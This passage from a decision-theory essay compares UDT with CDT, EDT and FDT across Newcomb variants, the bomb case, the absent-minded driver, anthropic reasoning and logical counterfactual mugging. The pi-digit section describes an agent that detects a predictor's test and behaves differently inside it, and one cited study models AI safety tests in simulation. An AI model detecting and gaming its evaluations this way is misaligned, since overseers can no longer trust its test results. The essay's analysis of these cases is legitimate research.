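Under the full-box rule, nobody can get more than $1,000,000, because anyone who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. The one-boxer and the conformist tie, since they act differently only when the box is empty, and neither of them will find it empty. A small chance of error favors the conformist. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the one-boxer averages $990,000 and the conformist $990,010, so a UDT agent should conform.

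Under the empty-box rule, the rebel does best. It finds the box full because it would have taken only that box had it been empty, and got nothing. It then takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. Whether UDT recommends taking one box therefore depends on which of the agent's answers the predictor uses.

An updateful agent that learns the rules before it looks may be able to commit itself to taking one box. In the same essay, an agent deposits $1,001 that it gets back only if it takes one box, so taking both would cost it a dollar more than it gained. An EDT agent seems to have good reason to make the deposit, because agents who make it find the box full. Once the agent has seen the boxes, it is too late for the deposit to help.

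### Choosing for a situation that never arises

Under the empty-box rule, the rebel's willingness to leave $1,000 behind is worth a million dollars, although with a perfect predictor it never has to do so. Choosing an action for a situation that the choice itself rules out still makes sense, because a policy assigns actions to inputs, and an input describing an empty box can occur in the predictor's calculation even when no empty box exists.

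Demski gives a more everyday example, in which a host cooks only dishes that he predicts his guest will eat. She should refuse any dish she dislikes, even one already in front of her, because her readiness to refuse stops him from cooking such dishes. This holds even if the host is never wrong, although the dish on the table then implies that she will eat it.

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) discusses a case with higher stakes. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true:

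- she has no termites and would pay on receiving the letter
- she has termites and would refuse to pay.

If t is the probability of termites, her policies have these average costs:

- paying: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
- refusing: t × $1,000,000

She should refuse, because her policy affects when the letter comes but has no effect on termites. CDT and UDT both recommend refusing. An EDT agent pays, since people who receive the letter and pay have no termites.

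If she would refuse, she can't be holding the letter and also have no termites, as she hopes. But the predictor had to consider that case when deciding whether to write to a house without termites, and he wouldn't send the letter there because she would refuse. Soares therefore advises the agent to reason as if it might be in a contradictory world, which it can rule out by refusing. Soares and Fallenstein similarly describe an updateless agent as acting as though it couldn't tell a real threat from the blackmailer's forecast of its reaction. But UDT doesn't require this doubt. The agent can be certain that the letter is real and still refuse, because it evaluates a policy that also covers the case the predictor imagined.

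### The bomb

These policies are harder to accept when the awkward situation occurs, as it does in a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking Left means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and put nothing there otherwise. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor.

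MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor imagined the agent would see, and one of his readers pointed out that this matters. If the predictor considered what the agent would do on finding Left empty, she would expect it to take Left, which is free, so a bomb could appear only by mistake. The agent's response to a visible bomb would then have no effect on her prediction, and UDT would recommend Right. Schmied removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

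Let D be how bad it is for the agent to burn to death, measured in dollars, and assume that it takes Left whenever Left is empty. Its two policies for a visible bomb then compare as follows:

| On seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If she is wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | no bomb, costs $0 | bomb, costs D | D ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take Right | bomb, costs $100 | no bomb, costs $0 | just under $100 |

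Taking Left is the better policy if D is less than about $10²⁶. If the agent puts D at a trillion dollars, the policy costs it a trillionth of a dollar on average. People run far greater risks of a terrible death to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop. An agent would prefer the policy of taking Right only if it put D above that threshold or refused to trade its life against money at all.

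But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that knows the state of the world and what each action will bring should take the action that brings it the most. Here, Right costs $100 and Left means an agonising death. Nobody will learn from the agent's example, and no future predictor will reward it for its resolve. No one gets the $100 that the policy was supposed to save, because the agent that would have found Left empty doesn't exist. An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging also accepts a certain loss for a benefit it can't receive, but it loses only $100, not its life.

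The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, adds a case that doesn't depend on such a rare error. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only those who, thirty years later, would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. You have now been awake for thirty years and must decide whether to cut off your leg. If waking is worth W to you and losing the leg reduces that value by L, the policy of cutting it off has an expected value of 0.999 × (W − L), against 0.001 × W for keeping it. Under UDT, you should cut it off unless L is more than about 99.9% of W. This is Parfit's hitchhiker with a much greater sacrifice and a thirty-year delay. Unlike the agent facing the bomb, you have benefited from your policy, but it is hard to believe that you should still cut off your leg when you have already had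 the benefit.

### Replies to the bomb

Some defenders of FDT borrow an idea that Neal used to defend one-boxing under CDT. They argue that the agent might be the predictor's simulation, in which case choosing Left would save the real agent from the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows that it is real. Schmied's version doesn't even require the predictor to run a simulation. Defenders of UDT don't need the simulation argument, but without it they have to defend the policy of choosing Left even for an agent that knows the bomb is real.

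*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) treats predictors as players in a game and compares the bomb to a ransomware attack. An extortionist considers locking a company's data and demanding $100. Attacking a company that refuses to pay would bring him expense and trouble, so he attacks only if he expects payment. A company that always refuses is almost never attacked, but once in a long while the extortionist misjudges it and the company loses its data. On this view, defenders of refusing accept the loss because they judge the policy as a whole, while critics judge the branch in which the loss occurs. The comparison makes refusing look sensible, but partly because a real company has to worry about future attacks, and MacAskill's story rules out any future encounter.

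UDT's recommendation also depends on how literally we take the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability f to a bomb being in Left whatever its policy, perhaps because the predictor is a fraud. Taking Left then costs about f × D on average, while taking Right still costs about $100, so Left is better only if f is below 100 ÷ D. If D is $100 million, that threshold is one in a million. A realistic prior would probably give more weight than that to frauds and faulty predictors, and UDT would then recommend Right. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts, but they may explain some of our reluctance to follow the theory.

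The reader who noticed the ambiguity thought that one form of the objection succeeds, at least against UDT as a theory for human beings. People may care especially about the person they are, as distinct from any copy or simulation. Someone with such values reasons that if she is a simulation, her choice won't affect how she fares, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she takes Right. UDT can't represent this preference, because its utility function ranges over whole histories of the world and doesn't mark any person in them as "me". Another reader replied, correctly, that even she would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, but she hasn't done so when she makes her choice.

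### Schwarz's case against FDT

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he found Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) unconvincing when he refereed their paper for a philosophy journal. He calls some of its recommendations insane. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin you, and you can escape by paying $1 once. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options. UDT also recommends refusing, so the objection applies equally to it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

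He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who face a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Refusers come out ahead only if we also count the threats they never receive, and even then only in some environments. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz imagines a demon who fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's game, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000.

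A UDT agent would take this possibility into account. If it gives prior probability N to facing the ordinary problem and R to facing the demon, then one-boxing in the ordinary problem is better by

999,000N − 1,000,000R

so the agent should two-box if R is more than 99.9% of N. As with No-mega in counterfactual mugging, the argument turns on the prior. One of Schwarz's readers thought that everyday life contains many situations like Newcomb's problem, in which people decide whether to trust someone after judging her character, and few like the demon's game.

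In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, which leaves him worse off than a CDT agent in his position. UDT makes the same recommendation if the father's choice depended on the same decision procedure and the son's own existence counts in his utility function. It avoids this result if the father merely had similar opinions.

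Some of Schwarz's criticisms of FDT don't apply to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does best in "fair" problems, and Schwarz can find no neutral definition of fairness that supports this. UDT doesn't need one, because its standard of success is expected utility according to the agent's own prior. Schwarz also asks whether we should hold FDT's answers in other problems fixed when we suppose that it gives a different answer in one. UDT 1.1 avoids this question by comparing whole policies, each of which specifies all the answers. But Schwarz also complains that nobody has explained how to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and that criticism does apply to UDT.

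Schwarz would rather change what agents want. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises. This is a good answer to anyone who recommends UDT because it makes agents cooperative or hard to threaten, but it leaves open what an agent should do if it cares only about money.

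### Best act or best policy

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which an agent follows when choosing. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and should rely on rules of thumb. He suggests using CDT to evaluate acts, characters and rules separately. Defecting may then be the best act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates.

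This is also the middle position that Weirich describes for Newcomb's problem. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a two-boxer called Rachel who doesn't envy a one-boxer's choice. She would like to have the one-boxer's disposition, so that the predictor fills the box, and then surprise everyone by taking both boxes. Schmied's "commitment theory" similarly separates a theory of rational choice from a theory of how to bind one's future self. In the discussion of Schmied's post, Dai objected that he didn't want to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational while there was still hope of a more elegant theory, on which one should do what is rational at all times.

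Demski also resists this reconciliation. He contrasts giving advice with designing an agent. An adviser considers a single decision point, made up of the agent's current beliefs and preferences and the actions open to it. A designer writes a decision procedure that assigns an action to every decision point. For the designer, a decision problem is a function that takes a procedure and returns a history of the world and a utility. The function can call the procedure at several decision points, as a predictor does, but has no access to its code. Demski argues that we need this fuller definition to check whether an agent could ever be in the situation described.

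He illustrates this with the smoking lesion, the version of the smoking problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. To put numbers on it, suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. The probability that a smoker has the lesion is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

while for a non-smoker it is under 3%. CDT recommends smoking. But if everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and only 20% of smokers have the lesion. A CDT agent who understands this can't believe the 69% figure, or can't believe that it applies to her. Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent if the agent's expectations match what actually happens when it faces the problem. With these figures, the smoking lesion is miscalibrated for CDT. It is miscalibrated for a population of EDT agents too, since they would all abstain and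 20% of them would still have the lesion.

In a starker example from MIRI's post, an agent can take $1 or $100, and knows that it will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray has disrupted its brain, which would mean a $1,000 hospital bill. An EDT agent takes the $1, which makes what it was told true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 without any cosmic ray, so the supposed knowledge was false. Demski thinks that this kind of miscalibration usually counts in a decision procedure's favor, because we can't fault the procedure for doing badly in a problem it could never face.

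Transparent Newcomb's problem is different because we can put any agent into it. Under the full-box rule, the predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw a full box, fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly, and lets the agent choose. When the agent makes the real choice, it has accurate beliefs about what is in front of it. We can therefore compare how different procedures perform, and those that take only one box when they see that it is full do better.

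This argument depends on whose beliefs have to be accurate. When the predictor considers a full box, it consults the procedure at a decision point where the agent believes the box holds a million dollars, which may not exist. Demski's preferred condition allows this. A stricter one would require accurate beliefs whenever anyone consults the procedure. The agent would then know only that the box appears full, and would have to allow that it might itself be part of the predictor's calculation. The stricter condition favours updateful theories, because it gives them the information they need to choose well after updating. Demski prefers the looser condition because it seems to cover more problems, but he is open to the idea that the two are equally general.

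Demski had made a related point in reply to MacAskill, writing that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite way of putting agents into it. In the bomb case, the predictor and her error rate provide one, and Left is the best policy by the probabilities that define the case. MacAskill had objected that judging choices by the prior leads to absurd results even in ordinary life, such as ordering an avocado sandwich because you once expected to prefer it, even though you have since found that you like hummus better. Demski answered that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever you turn out to like, so UDT also recommends hummus.

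The bomb case is harder to dismiss. Because the predictor occasionally errs, even an agent that takes Left can see a bomb and have accurate beliefs about what will happen, so calibration gives no reason to reject the case. Left does better only when we average over all the ways the problem could have gone, and the critic objects that the agent has no reason to care about that average once it has seen the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog insists that decision theory is about what is wise at the time of acting, and that how to program an AI is a separate question.

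Demski also argues from what makes something an agent. An agent's parts and decisions mostly serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin helps it swim and its heart pumps its blood, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. An updateful agent may be at odds with itself, since before looking into the boxes it would pay to prevent the choice it will later want to make. But Demski allows that an agent may care about different things at different decision points. Someone who wants money only in the real world can treat the result of Omega's coin toss as settling which world she cares about, and refuse to pay. Demski hasn't fully worked out this idea, but it seems to let a person who cares only about her actual life take Right.

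He also concedes that UDT has a drawback. An EDT agent needs only its current beliefs and preferences, and a CDT agent also needs causal information. A UDT agent needs a prior, which it can't recover from its beliefs when it faces the bomb. For each calibrated problem, some UDT procedure does best, but no single procedure does best in all of them, because different problems require different priors. MacAskill's story supplies the figure of one in a trillion trillion, but outside such stories an agent has to bring its own prior. Demski leaves open which facts, including mathematical ones, the agent should treat as known in that prior.

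## The absent-minded driver: whether beliefs about one's location can replace updatelessness

UDT asks an agent to act on a prior that it may no longer hold when it has to choose. The agent wouldn't need that prior if its current beliefs led to the same choices. Some defenders of CDT think current beliefs can lead to the same choices if the agent accepts that it doesn't know where it is. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the person looking at the boxes might be a simulation run by the predictor. The standard problem for studying this kind of uncertainty is the absent-minded driver, where it comes from forgetting rather than from a predictor's simulation.

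### The plan made in the bar

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver sitting in a bar, planning his trip home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

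He can't plan to leave at the second exit only. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, but he can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A UDT agent would follow that policy. LessWrong's entry *Absent minded driver dilemma* points out that only the driver's poor memory links the two choices. The poor memory is optional, because the driver could stand for an organisation that has to give the same instructions to several agents who can't talk to each other.

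Now he comes to an exit. He knew that he would, so he has learned nothing unexpected. Drivers who follow the plan always reach the first exit and reach the second two times in three, so three in every five exits they come to are first exits. He is therefore 60% confident that this is the first. If he continues with probability p from here on, he expects

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. That gives him 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan, so he seems to have a reason to leave more often. Yet a driver who used p = 1/3 from the start would average only 1. The one policy that he wouldn't revise in this way is to leave with probability 5/9, which averages about 1.19.

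The calculation treats his choice inconsistently. If he is at the first exit, the new p also governs what he will do at the second. If he is at the second, the new p makes no difference to what he did at the first, and his 60% confidence stays the same throughout. A CDT agent could instead suppose that he chooses only for this exit and will follow the plan at any other:

- leaving: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
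- continuing: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The options are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan always passes this test, though they saw some appeal in both ways of reasoning and didn't choose between them. Aumann, Hart and Perry argued more firmly in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox.

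### Two rules for beliefs about location

The driver could defend a figure other than 60%. Philosophers usually have this dispute about Sleeping Beauty, who is woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory of the first waking erased. They disagree about how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she keeps the probability of each world and divides it equally among the situations in that world that she can't tell apart from her own. Heads therefore stays at 1/2. (Some versions of SSA divide each world's probability among a wider class of observers.) Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she weights each situation by how often she would expect to be in it. The three possible wakings then get 1/3 each, so heads gets 1/3.

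The driver's 60% confidence that he is at the first exit follows from SIA. Under SSA, his confidence would be 2/3, which is the 1/3 chance that he leaves at the first exit plus half of the 2/3 chance that he reaches both. A CDT driver with that belief expects 4/3 from leaving and 5/3 from continuing, so he prefers to continue and abandons the best plan.

This doesn't refute SSA, because the right belief depends on how the agent thinks about its other self. Suppose someone offers Beauty a bet each time she wakes, in which she wins W dollars on heads and loses $1 on tails. On tails she loses twice, so before the toss she would want to accept only if W is more than 2. On waking, she accepts under these conditions:

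| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | W > 1 | W > 2 |
| EDT | W > 2 | W > 4 |

The CDT agent counts only the bet in front of her. The EDT agent expects to make the same choice at any other waking, so she counts the loss on tails as $2. SIA separately doubles the weight of tails. The second loss justifies one doubling, but CDT with SSA applies none and EDT with SIA applies two.

Piccione and Rubinstein argued against SSA with a bet of this kind, setting W at $1.10. Someone who takes the bet at every opportunity loses 45 cents on average. But *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) reports Rachael Briggs's point that such bets exploit a believer in SSA only if she also follows CDT. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) accordingly studies two pairings, CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA, as alternatives to choosing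 the best policy from the start.

### Why the best policy is stable

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves a similar result for agents that act repeatedly, have no memory, and choose based only on what they currently observe. The policy that is best as judged from the start is always one that a CDT agent using SIA would have no reason to deviate from.

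The driver shows why. Suppose that he continues with probability p at every exit. In proportion to how often he visits them, the first exit gets weight 1 and the second gets weight p. Continuing instead of leaving gains him 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second. The weighted total is

1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p

which is also the rate at which V(p) rises as p increases. So he wants to continue more often exactly when a slightly higher p would improve the plan. No slight change can improve the best plan, so a driver following it has no wish to deviate.

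EDT with SSA reaches the best policy more directly. The agent supposes that it acts the same way at every exit, and splits the probability of each possible journey among the exits on it. When it computes expected utility, it adds these shares back together and gets V(p). One of Taylor's readers noticed that the splitting and adding cancel out, and asked what they were for. The commenter who had proposed the method answered that they serve only to give an EDT agent beliefs about its location, and that they were mathematically nonsense.

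### A stable policy that earns half as much

Taylor's result doesn't hold in reverse. Suppose the payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. The driver should never leave. But if his policy is always to leave, he can be sure that he is at the first exit. If he continued just this once, he would reach the second exit, leave there as usual and get 0. He therefore leaves now and gets 1, and he can't discover by this reasoning that he could have had 2.

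The plan's value is now 1 − p + 2p². Starting from p = 0, any small increase in p lowers the value, although a large enough one raises it. The value is lowest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.875. Even there, a CDT driver finds leaving and continuing equally good and has no reason to change.

UDT 1.0 had the same problem in the $10/$20 game, but it is more severe here because the two selves see exactly the same thing. An EDT driver with SSA avoids it because he supposes that both selves change together. He could still go wrong in the $10/$20 game, where the selves see different sides of a coin. Avoiding that mistake requires comparing whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does.

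Stable policies are at least easier to find. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, note that finding the best policy in problems of this sort is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. They built 61 test problems, some modelling safety tests in which an AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation or whether it has been in one before. A popular commercial program that searches for the best policy failed on all but tiny cases. Methods that look only for a stable policy, one that a CDT agent would keep, handled much larger cases.

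### An agent that may be a simulation

Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent hearing that the coin landed tails. It does this only when the coin lands heads, because on tails it can ask the real agent. An agent that hears "tails" may be the real one, in which case the coin landed tails, or the simulation, in which case it landed heads. The two are equally likely, so paying is worth $4,950 on average, just as it was before the toss. The agent reaches this figure after hearing the result. Because it hasn't ruled out heads, it doesn't need to give weight to a world it has ruled out. In the same way, an agent that sees a full transparent box may be looking at a simulated one.

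If Omega runs the simulation before tossing the coin, there is a simulation on tails as well. SIA then assigns probability 1/3 each to being real on tails, simulated on tails and simulated on heads, so the expected value of paying is $3,300. This figure is smaller, but paying still breaks even at a prize of $100, as it does when the expected value is calculated before the toss. A CDT agent using SSA would assign these situations probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and would pay for any prize above $50, even though paying for a prize of $60, for example, loses money on average.

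Like Neal's defence of one-boxing, this argument works only if the simulation cares about what the real participant receives. A simulation that cared only about its own brief existence would have no reason to pay Omega. The driver's case doesn't need this assumption, because his other self is the same person a few miles down the road. Separate copies may not care about each other, and the *Anthropic decision theory tech report* shows that agents decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

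### Predictors that are not exact copies

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far the argument extends to predictors that are unreliable or don't simulate anybody. It begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. One can treat this predictor as tossing a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box at random or to simulate the agent and act on the result. The agent's credence that it is the simulation is 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 under SSA.

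With a million dollars at stake, the difference doesn't matter. But if the opaque box can hold only $2,500, one-boxing averages $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625, so the best policy is to take one box. A CDT agent also prefers one box by $167 if it uses SIA, but it prefers both boxes by $125 if it uses SSA.

Cooper and colleagues then consider anything in the world that responds to the probabilities with which the agent acts. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora isn't simulating Dorothea, but the formula is the same as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then did what the majority did with probability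 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Over the two decisions, that makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

A CDT agent with this belief could settle on any of three policies:

| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best of all policies, and the middle one is the worst.

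The response can be translated exactly into simulations only if it is a polynomial of a particular kind. If it is continuous, it can be approximated as closely as one likes by using more simulations. If it is differentiable, so that small changes in the agent's policy have roughly proportional effects, the agent can use beliefs that fit the response near its present policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that a CDT agent with such beliefs will keep a policy if and only if no small shift towards another action would improve it. The agent would therefore always keep the best policy, but it would usually keep some worse ones too.

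What the agent believes is less clear in these cases. For another version of the twins' problem, one of the paper's methods gives Dorothea a credence of 2/3 in being at one of Theodora's decisions, and another gives her 5/6. Both credences make the best policy stable. If these were ordinary beliefs about her location, it would be odd for two such different figures to work equally well. They look more like weights chosen to make CDT's calculations give the desired result, and the paper's stated aim is to find beliefs that justify good policies.

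### The poisoned wine

In some problems, no reasonable choice of weights leads to the best policy. Cooper and colleagues imagine an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if there was any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0 and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink.

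An agent that expects to follow this policy can be sure that the wine is good. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking now. If it is somehow the predictor's forecast, its choice makes no difference, since the real agent won't drink either way. So a CDT agent wants to drink. The proof assumes that the agent gives some credence to being the real agent and none to situations that have no chance of arising under its policy. An agent could avoid this conclusion by giving some credence to the wine being poisoned, even though it knows its policy rules that out. Soares gave similar advice about the termite letter.

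The wine problem depends on a sudden jump, from no poison at p = 0 to certain poison at any higher p. Another failure comes from copies that can't randomise independently. An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor simulates it once and puts $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in either at random if the simulation took neither. If the agent and its simulation always make the same choice, taking a box always loses $1, and the best policy is to decline. But an agent that expects to decline believes that one of the boxes holds $3, and values taking one at

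½ × $3 − $1 = 50 cents

so it wants to take a box. UDT gets both problems right, because it never asks what would happen if the agent departed from its policy just once.

### Real worlds and unreal ones

An agent can pay in counterfactual mugging without caring about a world that doesn't exist, if Omega predicts by simulation and the agent cares about what the real person receives. The agent is then uncertain whether it is the real person or the simulation, which gives it a reason to pay even if it cares only about the actual world. It can't easily get rid of this uncertainty, because an accurate simulation has to show its subject everything the real agent will see, including any supposed proof of being real.

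But the explanation covers only some predictors. Omega might work out what the agent's program returns by proving a theorem about it, as Nesov's Predict() could. In the card game, Bob only has to understand how Alice thinks. Alice, holding a Low card, can be quite sure that Bob isn't imagining her, and a CDT or EDT agent with that certainty shows the card. A UDT agent keeps it hidden because a policy of hiding it would have helped her if she had drawn a High card. Cooper and colleagues mention that the uncertainty can be extended to such cases if the agent identifies with anything that is bound to act as it does, conscious or not. This saves the conclusion, but "I might be the prediction" then no longer expresses doubt about anything Alice could find out.

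*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* separates how an agent forms beliefs about its location from whether it should evaluate actions by those beliefs or by its prior. The simulation argument changes only the beliefs. An agent persuaded by it will pay an Omega that predicts by simulating and refuse one that predicts by proving theorems, even if both are always right and offer the same terms. UDT recommends paying both, but the only grounds for paying the Omega that proves theorems are the agent's prior or a concern for what happens in a world the agent knows to be unreal.

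## A coin that is a digit of pi: treating mathematical facts as undecided

So far, the updateless agent has accepted losses for the sake of worlds that were unreal but possible. The coin could have landed heads, and Alice could have drawn a High card. One version of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, so the other world is impossible.

Omega says it has calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is even (it is an 8), so Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, provided the agent would hand over the $100 on an even digit. Nesov proposed this version to attack the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth couldn't have been different.

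Before the agent calculates the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. After calculating it, the agent knows the digit could never have been odd.

### The case for paying anyway

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev imagines an AI that has to write a successor program, which will face this mugging with the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to, and the AI gets whatever the successor wins. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of ½ will accept, so it writes a successor that pays, even if the successor finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. So an AI that never wants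 to replace its own way of deciding would have to keep its first probabilities for mathematical statements forever. Slepnev found this startling, since it seems to mean making bargains on behalf of worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

An agent that refuses to pay can also miss profitable bets. *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (Demski, posting as abramdemski, 2015) describes Sandy, who could bet with Omega on digits of pi too distant for either of them to predict. Omega offers good odds, say a win of $120 against a loss of $100, so each bet is worth $10 to her on average. But Omega can't force her to pay, and it won't bet with anyone it expects to default. Sandy is updateless about what she observes, so she would pay if she lost a bet on a coin. But if she lost a bet on a digit, she would discover that the world where she won is contradictory and drop it from her calculation,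 so paying would look like a pure loss. Omega foresees this and never offers her a bet.

Slepnev was responding to a bargaining problem of Dai's. One AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and the parity of a distant digit of pi determines which of them is in control. The AI in control can make either 10¹⁰ of the item it wants or 10²⁰ of the item the other wants. While neither knows the digit, both expect to do better by agreeing that whichever is in control will make what the other wants. Once they know the digit, the AI in control has nothing to gain by keeping the agreement. One participant in the discussion changed his mind several times and ended up unsure what the AI should do.

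### Pretending that a digit is different

With a coin, Omega can find out what the agent would do on tails by running the agent's program on the input "tails". This involves no contradiction, even if the coin landed heads. But suppose the game uses the 10,001st digit of pi, which is a 5, and Omega has to find out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. Omega can run the agent on the message "the digit is even", which works if the agent believes the message. But the agent may calculate the digit itself, get 5, and realise that this is a test.

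Such an agent can profit from the test. It pays if its calculation contradicts Omega, since paying inside a test costs it nothing, and refuses if the calculation agrees. To prevent this, Omega would have to change the agent's calculation as well, so that it also comes out even. If odd and even are equally likely beforehand, the average gains are:

| Policy | Omega changes only the message | Omega also changes the calculation |
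|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the calculation contradicts Omega | $5,000 | $0 |

Nesov had this kind of surgery in mind. If the agent's program contains the line "if the digit is even, pay", Omega can replace the test with "true" and see what happens. Martín Soto argued in a 2023 draft that there is no principled way to do this in general. If the digit were even, the agent's calculation would come out even too, so Omega should alter whichever part works out the parity. But there is no general rule for identifying that part. The agent might use a method nobody else has discovered, work with encrypted numbers, or run checks that detect tampering with its results. The digits of pi are also connected to other mathematics that the agent uses, so Omega would have to falsify more and more of it to make the pretence thorough.

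Two agents with the same policy could then receive different rewards, because Omega found the calculation in one and missed it in the other. This makes the problem unfair in Slepnev's sense. Schmied objected that some part of the computation must work out the parity, so the change is meaningful even if nobody knows how to make it. The objection seems right for a program with a separate routine for pi, but less so for one whose steps serve several calculations.

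Omega doesn't need to pretend if it is uncertain itself. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, and a predictor that considers both equally likely. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. Suppose the reward is $100. Taking $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 then averages

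½ × $5 + ½ × $110 = $57.50

while always taking the $10 averages $10. The predictor can ask what the agent does if the bit is 0 without supposing anything it knows to be false. But an agent that already knows the bit is 0 still loses $5 by following the better policy. Making the predictor's question precise therefore doesn't settle whether the agent should pay.

### Probabilities for mathematical claims

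To weigh both parities, the agent needs a probability for something it could in principle work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of being uncertain about a computer's output. We might not know the input, because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we might know exactly what the program does but not have worked out the answer, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. The second kind is logical uncertainty, and we can reduce it just by thinking.

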